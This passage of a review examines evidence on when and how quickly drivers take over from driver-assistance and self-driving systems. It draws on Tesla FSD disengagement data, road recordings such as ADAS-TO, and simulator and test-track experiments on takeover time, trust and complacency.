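A simple calculation supports Roth. Suppose the 9,300-mile figure came from a single critical disengagement. If such events occur at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the true figure runs from about 1,700 to about 370,000 miles. The 1,500 to 2,000 miles that Roth considers realistic overlaps the bottom of that range, so chance could explain the apparent collapse without any change in the software.

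Roth also checked whether inexperienced drivers caused the drop, since Tesla had offered version 14.2 to many owners as a free trial. Excluding volunteers with fewer than 50 logged miles changed the share of drives without a critical disengagement by at most half a percentage point. Only 17 volunteers had usable data on both versions 13 and 14, and 12 of them did as well or better on the newer version. Comparing the same people on both versions removes differences between drivers, but each driver may still have come to trust the car more and waited longer to take over.

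With version 14.3.2, the share of drives without any disengagement fell, while the share without a critical one barely changed. Owners were reporting needless braking and navigation errors at the time, and Roth concludes that the update had made the software worse. A count limited to safety-critical events would have shown almost no decline. This is one small example, but it weakens the argument that routine disengagements contain no useful information about a system.

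Roth also combines the tracker's figure with Tesla's claim of one major crash per 5.3 million miles under supervision, which gives about 2,700 critical disengagements per major crash. This ratio is not enough to work out how often the software would crash without a driver's supervision. If 1% of those disengagements prevented a major crash, drivers prevented 27 for each one that happened, and the software alone would have a major crash about every 190,000 miles. If 10% did, it would have one about every 20,000 miles. The tracker's counts cannot be used to choose between these percentages. The calculation also assumes that a few hundred volunteers drive like Tesla's customers in general.

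The choice of roads matters as much as the choice of drivers. Fortune (2025) examined the tracker in January 2025, after Elon Musk had called the software's progress exponential. Martinez, who runs the site, said owners logged 40 miles per critical intervention in city driving, up from 21. The combined figure for city and motorway driving was higher because motorway driving is simpler. The older version's average also included builds from before September 2024, when Tesla moved motorway driving from hand-written rules to a neural network. When only builds since that change were counted, the motorway improvement looked much closer to linear.

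### An outside test, and comparing the counts

In 2024 AMCI Testing, an independent vehicle-testing company, drove about 1,000 miles with Full Self-Driving and recorded more than 75 interventions, or roughly one every 13 miles. Unlike Tesla's customers, its testers were driving to evaluate the software. Tesla has since replaced the version they tested. AMCI's rate doesn't contradict the tracker's figure of 21 city miles per critical disengagement for software from about the same period, because AMCI's count was not limited to critical events.

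| Count | Who chose the roads | Who drove | Who decided what counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's old annual reports | The company | Its test drivers | The company, under the state's definition |
| California's new system-failure reports | The company | Its test drivers | The company, under a narrower state definition |
| FSD Community Tracker | Each owner | Volunteer owners | Each owner, under the site's definition |
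| AMCI's 2024 test | AMCI | AMCI's testers | AMCI |

These differences make comparisons between the counts unreliable. Roth nevertheless estimates that around 2031 Tesla will reach the level Waymo had when it removed its safety drivers. He gives that level as about 30,000 city miles between disengagements, which he converts to 48,000 miles on all roads. The forecast rests on six data points, and by 2032 its 90% prediction interval spans roughly a factor of 100. Even a precise forecast would compare takeovers by Waymo's employees, on roads Waymo chose, with takeovers by Tesla owners on their own trips.

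Tesla's May 2026 update shows owners how many miles the car has driven since the last human intervention, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14.3.3 (2026.14.6.6) adds a new FSD intervention-free live streak counter*. An owner with several hundred miles on the counter has a small reason to wait another second before braking. If many owners did so, the tracker's figure could rise, and no one could tell why from its counts. Detecting the delay would require recordings of speed, distance and pedal use around each takeover.

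## Road recordings of when drivers take over

Wang and Zhou's ADAS-TO dataset contains 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers, from 2,585 drives in 99 car models. The cars carried openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software from the company comma.ai. Openpilot was driving in about a third of the clips. In the rest, the car's factory system drove while openpilot recorded. Some drives come from Wang and Zhou's group in Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed the others.

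Each clip lasts 20 seconds, with the logged disengagement at its midpoint. It includes video of the road ahead, the car's speed, pedal and steering signals, and the distance and speed of the vehicle in front.

Reviewers attributed 60% of the clips in the dataset to ordinary manoeuvres: 4,192 to turns, 3,090 to stops for traffic lights or signs, and 2,581 to lane changes. They set aside another 254 as unusual or unclear. After a final check, Wang and Zhou analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver kept following the lane or another vehicle.

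This sorting relies on judgement. When team members relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first label, they agreed with it 79.4% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Leaving out lane changes may also have removed some of the most informative cases, such as a driver swerving into the next lane to avoid a stopped car.

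Drivers usually took over while they still had plenty of room. Wang and Zhou screened 5,781 takeovers at more than walking pace for signs of danger. Of the 3,662 with a usable time to collision, 142 (3.9%) had one below 2 seconds in the five seconds after disengagement. Only 85 of the 5,781 (1.5%) involved braking harder than 5 m/s².

### Why the margin shrinks after the driver acts

Wang and Zhou measure time from the logged disengagement. The driver's first input typically came a fraction of a second earlier, so the few seconds after disengagement matter more. Among 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead, 78.5% had a lower minimum time to collision in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before.

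The arithmetic of TTC explains much of this. Let *s* be the gap, *c* the closing speed, and *b* the amount by which the car decelerates more than the vehicle in front. TTC is *s*/*c*, and it changes at a rate of

−1 + *sb*/*c*²

seconds per second. This gives the threshold mentioned earlier: TTC rises only when *b* exceeds *c*²/*s*. If the vehicle in front holds its speed, avoiding a collision takes only half as much braking, *c*²/2*s*. A driver who brakes at a rate between the two will avoid the crash, even though TTC keeps falling at first.

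Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s is 40 m behind one travelling at a steady 20 m/s. The driver must brake at 1.25 m/s² or more to avoid a collision, and time to collision (TTC) will rise immediately only if the braking exceeds 2.5 m/s². If the driver brakes at a steady 2 m/s², the car will avoid a collision, but TTC will fall at first.

| Seconds after braking starts | Gap | Closing speed | TTC |
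|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 m | 10 m/s | 4.0 s |
| 1 | 31 m | 8 m/s | 3.9 s |
| 2 | 24 m | 6 m/s | 4.0 s |
| 3 | 19 m | 4 m/s | 4.8 s |
| 4 | 16 m | 2 m/s | 8.0 s |
| 5 | 15 m | 0 | none |

Time to collision (TTC) is lowest about 1.1 seconds after braking starts, even with no delay from the driver or the brakes. This is close to the 1.2 seconds in Wang and Zhou's average curve for braking cases, but the match is partly luck because the timing depends on the speeds and the gap.

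The 78.5% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well drivers took over. If TTC is still falling at disengagement, it will usually reach its minimum afterwards, whatever the driver does. TTC at disengagement thus overstates the margin left at the closest moment. Peak deceleration is a better guide, and it generally exceeded the minimum needed to avoid a collision.

It is harder to establish how quickly the danger passed. Wang and Zhou count a conflict as resolved once the time to collision has returned to its earlier level, or the car has stopped closing on the vehicle in front, for at least a second. They estimate that about three-quarters of the 2,031 conflicts resolved within five seconds, but they observed this in only 1,021. In 772 others the record of the vehicle in front ended first, and in 34 the driver switched the system back on. Depending on how those cases turned out, the true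 share could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. The estimate assumes that conflicts whose records were cut short resemble those still being recorded, an assumption that fails for takeovers themselves. A record may end because the vehicle in front turned off the road, in which case the danger is over, or because the sensors lost track of it while the danger remained.

### Vehicles missing from the log

Wang and Zhou watched the video of 749 takeovers that they had flagged for low margins, abrupt movements or strong driver responses. The most common situation was rapid closing on a vehicle ahead, with 323 cases. Sharp bends accounted for 122 and sudden cut-ins for 82.

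In 97 of the rapid-closing cases, the video showed a vehicle in the car's path that was missing from the logged signals, appeared in them late or was recorded inconsistently. These cases are the most likely in the dataset to be silent failures. However, the log does not include the factory system's choice of which vehicle to follow, so the system may have detected a vehicle that the recorded signals lack. The clips do not show which part of the car caused the mismatch.

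### Excess looming

Wang and Zhou judge whether a system was late by comparing it with their model of human braking. They fitted this car-following model, which dates from 1961, to 822 takeovers in which the driver went on following the same vehicle for at least five seconds. In the fitted model, the driver brakes at

3.21 × *v*⁰·⁷⁴ × *s*⁻⁰·²² × looming

in m/s², where *v* is the car's speed and *s* the gap. The gap and the looming (closing speed divided by gap) are those of about a third of a second earlier. Doubling the looming doubles the braking. In the example in the table, the looming is 0.25 per second at the start, and the model driver would brake at about 4.4 m/s², ignoring the short delay. Wang and Zhou tested the model on drivers they had left out of the fitting. Given the actual movements of the vehicle in front, its simulated gaps over five seconds were typically off by about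 1.3 m.

To score a moment of assisted driving, the researchers simulate the preceding second with the model driver starting in the car's exact situation and the vehicle in front moving as it really did. *Excess looming* is how much the real car's looming exceeds the model driver's at the end of that second, or zero if the real car's looming is lower.

For example, if an assisted car closes on the vehicle ahead at a steady 5 m/s, the gap might shrink from 45 to 40 m in one second. Its looming is then 5/40, or 0.125 per second. If the model driver would have slowed by 1 m/s over that second, the gap would be about 40.5 m, the closing speed 4 m/s and the looming 0.099 per second. The assisted car's looming exceeds the model driver's by 0.026 per second. That excess would be unusually large in Wang and Zhou's main sample, where the median was 0.0036 and only a tenth of the values exceeded 0.0146.

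The odds of disengagement rose 20% for each 0.01 per second of excess, after adjusting for the car's speed, closing speed, current looming and how fast the looming was changing. The main sample has 308 disengagements in 17,013 quarter-second intervals, or about 1.8%, so 20% higher odds means a rate of about 2.2%. The rate in ordinary driving would be much lower, because Wang and Zhou chose a sample rich in takeovers. The increase in odds was smaller, about 12%, when they limited the sample to takeovers that had comparison approaches from the same drive.

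Excess looming adds little to prediction, raising the model's AUROC from 0.756 to 0.765. AUROC, the usual score, is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to an interval that ended in disengagement than to one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A flexible machine-learning model that used the last second of motion did about as well.

Wang and Zhou also tested the model as an alarm. When they set it to go off in about 5% of the approaches without a takeover, it detected 148 of the 308 disengagements, but only 90 of those at least a second ahead. In the other cases, drivers presumably responded to things that distances and speeds do not capture, such as brake lights two cars ahead, or disliked how the car was driving.

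So excess looming is more useful for describing takeovers than for warning of them. Drivers tend to step in when the car closes in faster than a person would, which is a fair reason for a manufacturer to make its system brake earlier. However, the standard for how a person would drive comes from people who had just decided to take over, and they may have braked harder than on an ordinary drive.

### Takeovers made from preference

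For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024), Schwager, Grimm and colleagues lent test cars to Porsche employees for a week of commuting. The cars had a Level 1 system, which used maps, traffic signs and sensors to manage speed while the driver steered. After each intervention, the driver recorded a spoken note of the reason. The 17 employees with usable data intervened 3,335 times in 92.8 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes.

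Drivers in Schwager and colleagues' study adjusted a Porsche system once every 1.3 km, based on their average speed. AMCI's testers, who drove Full Self-Driving the same year, intervened about once every 21 km. The Porsche system handled a narrower set of driving tasks, and Schwager and colleagues counted every adjustment, including changes to the set speed that left the system on.

Averaged across drivers, 53.7% of the interventions came from personal preference. Another 27.7% were for traffic situations the system was not designed to handle, mostly giving way and stopping at red lights. Wrong data from maps or sensors caused 12.3%, and the rest were accidental or unexplained. Schwager and colleagues add the preference and wrong-data shares and conclude that 66% of interventions would be unnecessary if the system had perfect data and adapted to each driver.

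That figure depends on treating what the drivers wanted as acceptable. In roughly a fifth of all interventions, drivers used the control lever or the accelerator to go above the speed limit on a straight road. To make those interventions unnecessary, the car would have to break the speed limit on its own.

Failures to detect a vehicle ahead accounted for only about 3% of interventions, or roughly one every 45 km. Engineers would most want to find these interventions, but a log of pedal and lever inputs would mix them with all the others, and neither the speed nor the strength of the braking would reliably distinguish them.

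The notes also show differences between drivers that a log would not. When the speed limit was about to drop, six of the 17 drivers made over 80% of the interventions that delayed the slowdown. A late takeover by one of these drivers may be a habit rather than a sign of inattention. Schwager and colleagues chose people who already knew the system and the route, because newcomers drove more cautiously in pilot tests. But drivers can explain only why they acted, and someone who brakes because the car "felt too fast" into a bend can't say whether it would have made the bend.

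### Safety drivers who overrule a human

In *Learning from Disengagements*, Hans and Adamy (2025) studied safety drivers taking over from human trainees rather than from self-driving software. The trainees were learning to drive cars remotely by video link for Vay, the company where Hans works. Between August 2023 and December 2024, 25 trainees drove 14,292 km in Las Vegas with a safety driver in the car, in daylight and on streets with limits of up to 35 mph. Hans and Adamy analysed 183 takeovers, about one every 78 km. They included only those in which the trainee had made an error and the safety driver had acted appropriately, and excluded those caused by technical faults or other road users' mistakes.

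Thirty-five of the takeovers happened because the trainee braked too late for a stop sign or traffic light. In 27 of these, the trainee had driven less than 200 km remotely. In 25 of those 27, the trainee called out the sign or light but then did not brake hard enough. The safety driver therefore knew that the trainee had seen the hazard and still had to take over. Similarly, when a car shows an obstacle on its screen, the driver has evidence that the software has detected it, but not that the car will brake in time.

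Takeovers became less frequent over a trainee's first 400 km and then levelled off. Hans and Adamy attribute this to learning, which is plausible, but safety drivers may also have waited longer with trainees they had come to trust. Only 16 of the 25 trainees contributed data between 500 and 800 km, so the later figures may also leave out some of the weaker ones.

Hans and Adamy had video of the errors and had already removed the takeovers they did not consider appropriate, but they still write that it is unclear whether the errors would have led to danger.

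### The MIT studies of Autopilot

Much of the earlier road evidence comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where researchers fitted cameras and data recorders to cars with assistance systems. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, from Lex Fridman's group, covers Tesla's older system, which drivers in the study used for 34.8% of their miles. The group reviewed 18,928 disengagements and identified 8,729 "tricky situations". It concluded that drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning they still noticed hazards and chose sensibly when to take over.

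*MIT Study*, a summary by Rei on the news site Slashdot, breaks down a slightly different total of 8,682 situations. Drivers acted before the situation developed in 90.6% of them and responded quickly in another 4.5%. No responses were slow or missing, and the remaining 4.9% were classed as "other".

The zero is less impressive than it looks because the group searched for tricky situations only around disengagements, so a hazard that the driver overlooked and Autopilot handled would not have entered the sample. The sample also contains no crashes, so the worst misses are absent. The 90.6% are precautionary takeovers, and nobody knows how many of those situations Autopilot would have managed.

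Even at face value, the sample is too small to support strong claims about vigilance. Autopilot drove about 112,500 of the 323,384 miles in Rei's summary. With no misses in that distance, Kalra and Paddock's calculation for failure-free driving rules out only rates above one miss per 37,500 miles, with 95% confidence. Most misses would not end in a crash, but 37,500 miles is still far below the millions of miles between major collisions that Tesla reports.

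In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, Edward Niedermeyer criticizes the choice of drivers. Some were Tesla owners who had joined through forums and social networks. Others drove MIT's own cars after background checks and more training than a buyer would get. Niedermeyer discloses that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that this affected his view of the work. His point about recruitment still holds, because people who volunteer for a study of a car they admire may watch the road more carefully than usual.

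Other MIT researchers, including Morando and Gershon, studied where drivers looked. They had begun with takeovers that drivers started themselves, in *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020). A later paper, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements*, draws on 290 non-critical disengagements on highways. Glances away from the road were longer with Autopilot on than with it off. Of the glances down or at the centre of the dashboard that were unrelated to driving, 22% lasted more than 2 seconds.

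At 20 m/s, a car covers 40 m in two seconds. In the earlier worked example, a driver with a one-second reaction time had to decide to brake by a time to collision (TTC) of 2.4 seconds. A driver who looks down at a TTC of 4 seconds and looks up at 2 seconds has missed that deadline.

*Visual attention and steering wheel control* followed 16 Tesla owners and found that their behaviour changed as soon as they switched Autopilot on. The share of glances down or at the centre of the dashboard rose above 18%, and the share of hands-free driving increased by 32%. These results don't necessarily contradict those of Fridman's group, because drivers may look away mainly when the road is calm and take over early when they see trouble coming. The danger is that a hazard appears while the driver is looking away, and a few hundred uneventful disengagements include almost no such cases.

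Gershon and colleagues examined 428 disengagements by 14 Cadillac drivers using Super Cruise and sorted the drivers' reasons into strategic (such as leaving the motorway), manoeuvring (such as overtaking) and control (such as correcting the car's position). Another team grouped 739 takeovers by 16 Cadillac and Tesla drivers into normal, braking, accelerating and evasive. Schwager and colleagues consider such groupings rough, because nobody had recorded the drivers' actual reasons. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports interviews in which Tesla users were asked for their reasons, although people asked long afterwards may not remember individual takeovers.

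### Who drove, and what went unrecorded

| Recordings | Who could take over | Reason for the takeover | Driver's gaze | Driving without a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhou | Drivers of cars running openpilot | Inferred from video and signals | Not recorded | A sample of approaches |
| Schwager and colleagues | Porsche employees | Spoken note | Not recorded | Whole commutes |
| Hans and Adamy | Vay's safety drivers | Judged from video | Not analysed | Total distance |
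| *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* | Tesla owners and screened volunteers | Judged from video | Recorded | Total miles |

People who run openpilot and share their drives are probably more interested in the technology and more familiar with its weaknesses than ordinary customers. They might take over earlier than other owners for that reason, or later because they enjoy seeing what the system can do. The five most prolific drivers supplied 75 of the 308 disengagements in Wang and Zhou's main sample. When Wang and Zhou excluded those drivers, the association with excess looming remained, at 24% higher odds per 0.01, but this check cannot correct for a trait that most of the drivers share.

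Lending cars to recruited drivers avoids part of this problem. In the *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, researchers from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lent ten cars to 120 people for four weeks each. They drove 216,585 miles, 70,384 of them with both steering and speed automation on. Researchers can calculate takeovers per mile from these totals, but not from Wang and Zhou's clips. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people new to partial automation through their first month with Autopilot, so they could watch habits form. But a month may be too short for the complacency that Zhao and colleagues expect, which depends on the software making fewer and fewer mistakes.

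The missing gaze data matters most for the late takeovers, because it would help distinguish drivers who waited deliberately from those who noticed the hazard late. But even with it, researchers could learn little from the 142 takeovers in ADAS-TO with a time to collision below 2 seconds about how reaction time varies with distraction, speed or warning. To measure that, they have to create the hazard themselves, in a simulator or on a test track.

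## Simulator and test-track experiments on late takeover

In the usual experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator while software drives a simulated car along a motorway. The researchers often give the volunteer another task, such as a game on a tablet. Then a warning sounds, and the volunteer has a fixed number of seconds to take over before the car reaches something the software cannot handle.

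That number of seconds is the *time budget*. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, defines it as the time the car would need to reach the problem if it kept its lane and speed. For a stationary obstacle, this is the TTC at the moment of the warning. *Takeover time* runs from the warning to the driver's first deliberate input. Researchers usually count an input as deliberate if the driver steers more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal more than 10% of its travel. The margin at takeover is the time budget minus the takeover time, so a driver who has 7 seconds and brakes after 3 has a margin of 4 seconds.

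Most of these experiments test systems that let the driver look away and are designed to warn the driver to take over. Drivers supervising a system can't count on a warning, and there is much less research on silent failures, in which no warning comes.

### Takeovers after a warning

Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013), in *Take over!*, put 32 BMW employees in a simulator travelling at 120 km/h. They told participants that the system was flawless and nobody needed to watch the road. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved and uncovered a crash in the lane, and the warning sounded at the same moment. Half the participants had 5 seconds to respond and half had 7. The researchers excluded four people whose eye movements showed they were paying extra attention to the road. Thirteen others drove the same route manually, with no warning.

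| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First braking after the warning | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering after the warning | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Average peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

The acceleration figures combine braking and swerving, and a high value means that the tyres are close to losing grip.

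Drivers given more time to take over acted later but still had more time left when they acted. At 120 km/h, a driver with the 5-second budget who braked after 2.06 seconds had to decelerate at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time, compared with 4.3 m/s² for a driver with the 7-second budget who braked after 3.10 seconds. Takeover time therefore depends on the time available and is not a fixed human reaction time, because drivers spend part of any extra time working out what is going on.

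Gold and colleagues conclude that a shorter time budget produces faster but worse takeovers. Three people with the 5-second budget stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder, and few people in either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests, because only 28 people remained in the analysis and the difference in peak acceleration between the two budgets could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.42). The contrast with manual driving is statistically clearer.

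In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people to resume control in a simulator during ordinary motorway driving at 70 mph, with no emergency. Responses ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. People with a secondary task were slower and varied more. The slowest responses do not show what drivers could manage in an emergency, because the participants faced no consequences for responding slowly. The researchers also cautioned against using data from emergencies to decide how much notice drivers need for routine handovers, according to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*. In an earlier review, they had found that drivers without time pressure took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer at the median, as Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues note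 in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*.

The largest synthesis, a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, covers 129 studies. According to Wang and Zhou's summary, it estimates the effects of time budget, urgency, secondary tasks and warning type. Liang and colleagues describe an analysis of 520 cases from the literature, in which mean takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and average 2.72 seconds. In the examples they give, urgent situations generally shorten takeover time and mentally demanding tasks lengthen it. The evidence on the effect of age is conflicting.

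Takeover times also have a long upper tail, so a carmaker that designs for the average driver leaves many people short of time. Researchers recommend time budgets ranging from 5 to 15 seconds. For studies that reported both a recommended budget and a typical takeover time, Liang and colleagues subtracted the second from the first. On average, 6 seconds remained after the driver's first input, more than twice the 2.65 seconds before it.

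A longer time budget helps only up to a point. Drivers may mistake a very early warning for a false alarm, and one study found that a 7-second budget was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

### Quick takeovers and safe ones

How quickly a driver first responds is a poor guide to how long they need to get the car under control. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), drivers pressed a button to take over 3.12 seconds after the warning on average, and all of them did so within 5.55 seconds. They then took another 3.89 seconds on average to regain control of the car. This second phase ranged from almost nothing to 21.2 seconds, so recording only the button press would have missed most of the differences between drivers.

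Part of the difficulty may be physical, because automatic steering interrupts the way drivers' eyes guide their hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers had to avoid an obstacle. Those who took over from automatic steering strayed further sideways and had a shorter time to collision than those who had been steering all along.

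Researchers have no agreed way to score a takeover. Liang and colleagues counted 38 measures, some of which can give a good score to an unsafe takeover. For example, a driver can keep the minimum time to collision with an obstacle high by braking abruptly, but this may leave the car behind with too little room.

### Silent failures on a test track

When the system gives no warning, takeover time has no starting point. Researchers can instead count back from the moment of impact to find how much time was left when the driver took over.

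*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, run on a track near Gothenburg. The 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work as test drivers or develop driving automation. Each sat for 30 minutes behind the wheel of a car that steered itself and followed a lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The lead vehicle then swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane about 60 m or 3 seconds away.

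For the first 30 participants, the car braked by itself at a time to collision of 2 seconds. Only six of them steered away, and only one did so before the car braked. The braking hid how many of the others would have acted in time. This is the reverse of the censoring in disengagement data, where the driver's takeover hides what the car would have done.

For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor warned them. Sixteen of them had read a two-page manual that explained their role and the car's limitations. The other 60 had received half an hour of training, which told them that the car did not detect objects on the road. All 76 got a reminder if they looked away for too long, and 30 also got one if they took their hands off the wheel.

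| Preparation | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on road | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Car | 15 | 5 |

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but with about 15 drivers in each, only a very large difference would have reached significance. Training and reminders did not eliminate crashes, but the experiment can't show whether they prevented some, because no group faced the same failure without them. No one drove the route manually either, so the share of crashes due to automation is unknown.

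### Why drivers who were watching did not act

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reanalyzed the video of the same 76 drivers to time their reactions. The drivers had also been asked after the event how far they had trusted the car to handle it. All 21 drivers who crashed were among the 46 with high trust, while none of the 26 with low trust crashed.

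The two groups noticed the obstacle at about the same time. It was briefly visible from the crest of a hill, and the median driver in each group showed surprise a little over 7 seconds before reaching it. But the median low-trust driver started to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and the median high-trust driver 1.1 seconds before. At 70 km/h, the 0.8-second difference amounts to 16 m.

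Most drivers who avoided the obstacle steered around it, which was easy on a track with no oncoming traffic. If they had needed to stop, the median low-trust driver would have had to brake at 5.1 m/s² and the median high-trust driver at 8.8 m/s². The high-trust figure exceeds the 7 m/s² available in the earlier worked example. On a busy two-lane road, some of the high-trust drivers who swerved successfully would probably have hit something.

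Victor and colleagues suggest as an explanation that the drivers expected the car to act. In interviews, 11 of the 16 trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to intervene. One driver who had read the manual described being about to steer away from the bag but holding back because the car would surely do it. The waiting driver in the worked example also delayed, but on purpose.

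Asking about trust after the event weakens this evidence, because people who have just hit an obstacle may explain it by saying that they trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore call the link an association. They also summarise an experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues (2019) that avoids the problem by comparing drivers using ordinary cruise control, which only holds a set speed, with drivers using adaptive cruise control. When the vehicle ahead braked and the adaptive system did not respond or give a warning, its users braked later than the other group. Neither group had a foot on the accelerator to keep the car moving, so the main difference was what they expected the car to do.

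Pipkorn and colleagues explain the delay with a theory called predictive processing. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts what the eyes will see next, and a person acts when the prediction is wrong by enough. A driver who expects the car to brake late also expects the vehicle ahead to look larger for a moment, so its growing image does not at first seem to call for action. Drivers may instead accumulate evidence more slowly after a period of automated driving. Existing data can't distinguish between these explanations, which suggest different remedies, because better instruction might correct a false expectation but would not speed up perception.

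### Complacency

*Automation complacency* is a decline in monitoring after a system has worked well for some time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. The better a system performs, the less attention its operators pay and the less able they are to step in when it fails.

In the first part of the Volvo experiment, where the car gave no reminders, monitoring declined within half an hour. Eleven of the 30 participants looked away from the road or closed their eyes for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. None of the 16 drivers who had the manual and the reminders looked away for that long.

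Reminders can therefore keep a driver's eyes on the road, but Victor and colleagues argue that the driver must also understand that it is time to act. Their point holds for the last few seconds, when nearly everyone was looking ahead. Attention earlier in the drive also mattered. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of those who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road over the preceding half hour. A camera that checks gaze would also miss some lapses because, as *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) points out, people's minds wander during monotonous driving.

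Seeing one failure did not make drivers noticeably more careful. The 16 drivers with the manual had seen the car drift into the next lane 15 minutes before the bag appeared, and six of them had let it drift until it corrected itself. Five of the 16 then hit the bag, about the same proportion as among drivers who had seen no earlier failure. They may have learned from the drift to watch only the steering.

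Zhao and colleagues' prediction that drivers get worse at catching errors as the software improves goes beyond these results. Testing it would require varying the car's reliability, but every participant in the Volvo experiment drove an almost perfect car. Victor and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2013) of 18 studies in fields such as aviation and process control, which found that operators with more automation did better at routine work but worse at recovering from failures. This is good evidence of a general tendency, but it doesn't show how many tenths of a second a more reliable update will add to drivers' takeover times.

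### Failures in bends and late warnings

Drivers in the Volvo experiment who had to keep their hands on the wheel steered no earlier than the others. Their problem was deciding to act, which holding the wheel does not help with. Pipkorn and colleagues caution that steering failures may be different, citing a 2017 study by Llaneras and colleagues in which requiring drivers who ignored reminders to put their hands on the wheel led to more successful responses when the car drifted out of its lane without warning.

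*Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023) supports that caution. In a simulator, 32 drivers met a bend that their Level 2 system could not handle, and all of them entered the oncoming lane. Their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds because they first had to put their hands back on the wheel.

A rough calculation shows why that is too slow. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s enters a bend with a radius of 300 m and stops steering. It is 0.9 m off its path after 1.18 seconds and 2 m after 1.74 seconds. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m to spare on each side, so even the fastest of these drivers would cross the line.

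The same drivers also experienced phantom braking, which is needless automatic emergency braking. Pressing the accelerator would have overridden it, but 25 of the 32 did not manage to do so, although the researchers had told half of the group about the system in the terms of a real owner's manual. An override is of little use when a driver has only a second or two to remember it.

A takeover warning can come so late that the failure is effectively silent. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) tested two production-style systems in real cars and provoked lane departures. One car requested a takeover an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. The fastest steering reaction in the simulator took more than twice as long as either warning allowed.

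In *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions*, Bauchwitz and Cummings (2020) tested three Model 3s with a driver who ignored the road and kept hands off the wheel. The timing of alerts varied both between the cars and within the same car. The cars did best in extreme bends and worst at seemingly simpler tasks such as detecting a lane departure. Tesla has replaced that software many times since, so the results are weak evidence about its current cars. They do show that laboratory experiments, in which warnings always sound on cue, can overstate how reliably a real system warns its driver.

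### From the laboratory to the road

The 28% crash rate on the Volvo track comes from an experiment in which every driver met a hazard that appeared 3 seconds away, so it does not estimate the crash rate on public roads. Most drivers in Wang and Zhou's road recordings took over with plenty of room. To estimate a crash rate for the road, researchers would need to know how often such hazards arise there and how often the software misses them.

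The lack of real danger probably inflated the rate too. The obstacles were soft, there was no other traffic, and a safety driver sat in the back seat. Some participants said afterwards that they had known it was a controlled test and that hitting the obstacle would probably have been harmless. Two of the five people who hit the bag after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene. Company employees may also trust their employer's car more than a customer would.

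Short exposure could bias the results in either direction. A half-hour drive is long for these experiments. *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) compared failures early and late in drives of about 15 minutes, and its 40 participants had little or no experience of automated driving. An owner with a year of trouble-free commuting may be more complacent than these participants, but may also know which junction the car handles badly.

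Absolute takeover times transfer poorly between settings. Liang and colleagues compare an average of 2.72 seconds in the research literature with an average of 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The manufacturers' drivers may have been watching the road while many of the experimental volunteers were playing games, or the timing may have started at different points. An engineer who used the shorter figure for a distracted owner, or the longer one for an alert test driver, could be wrong by more than a second.

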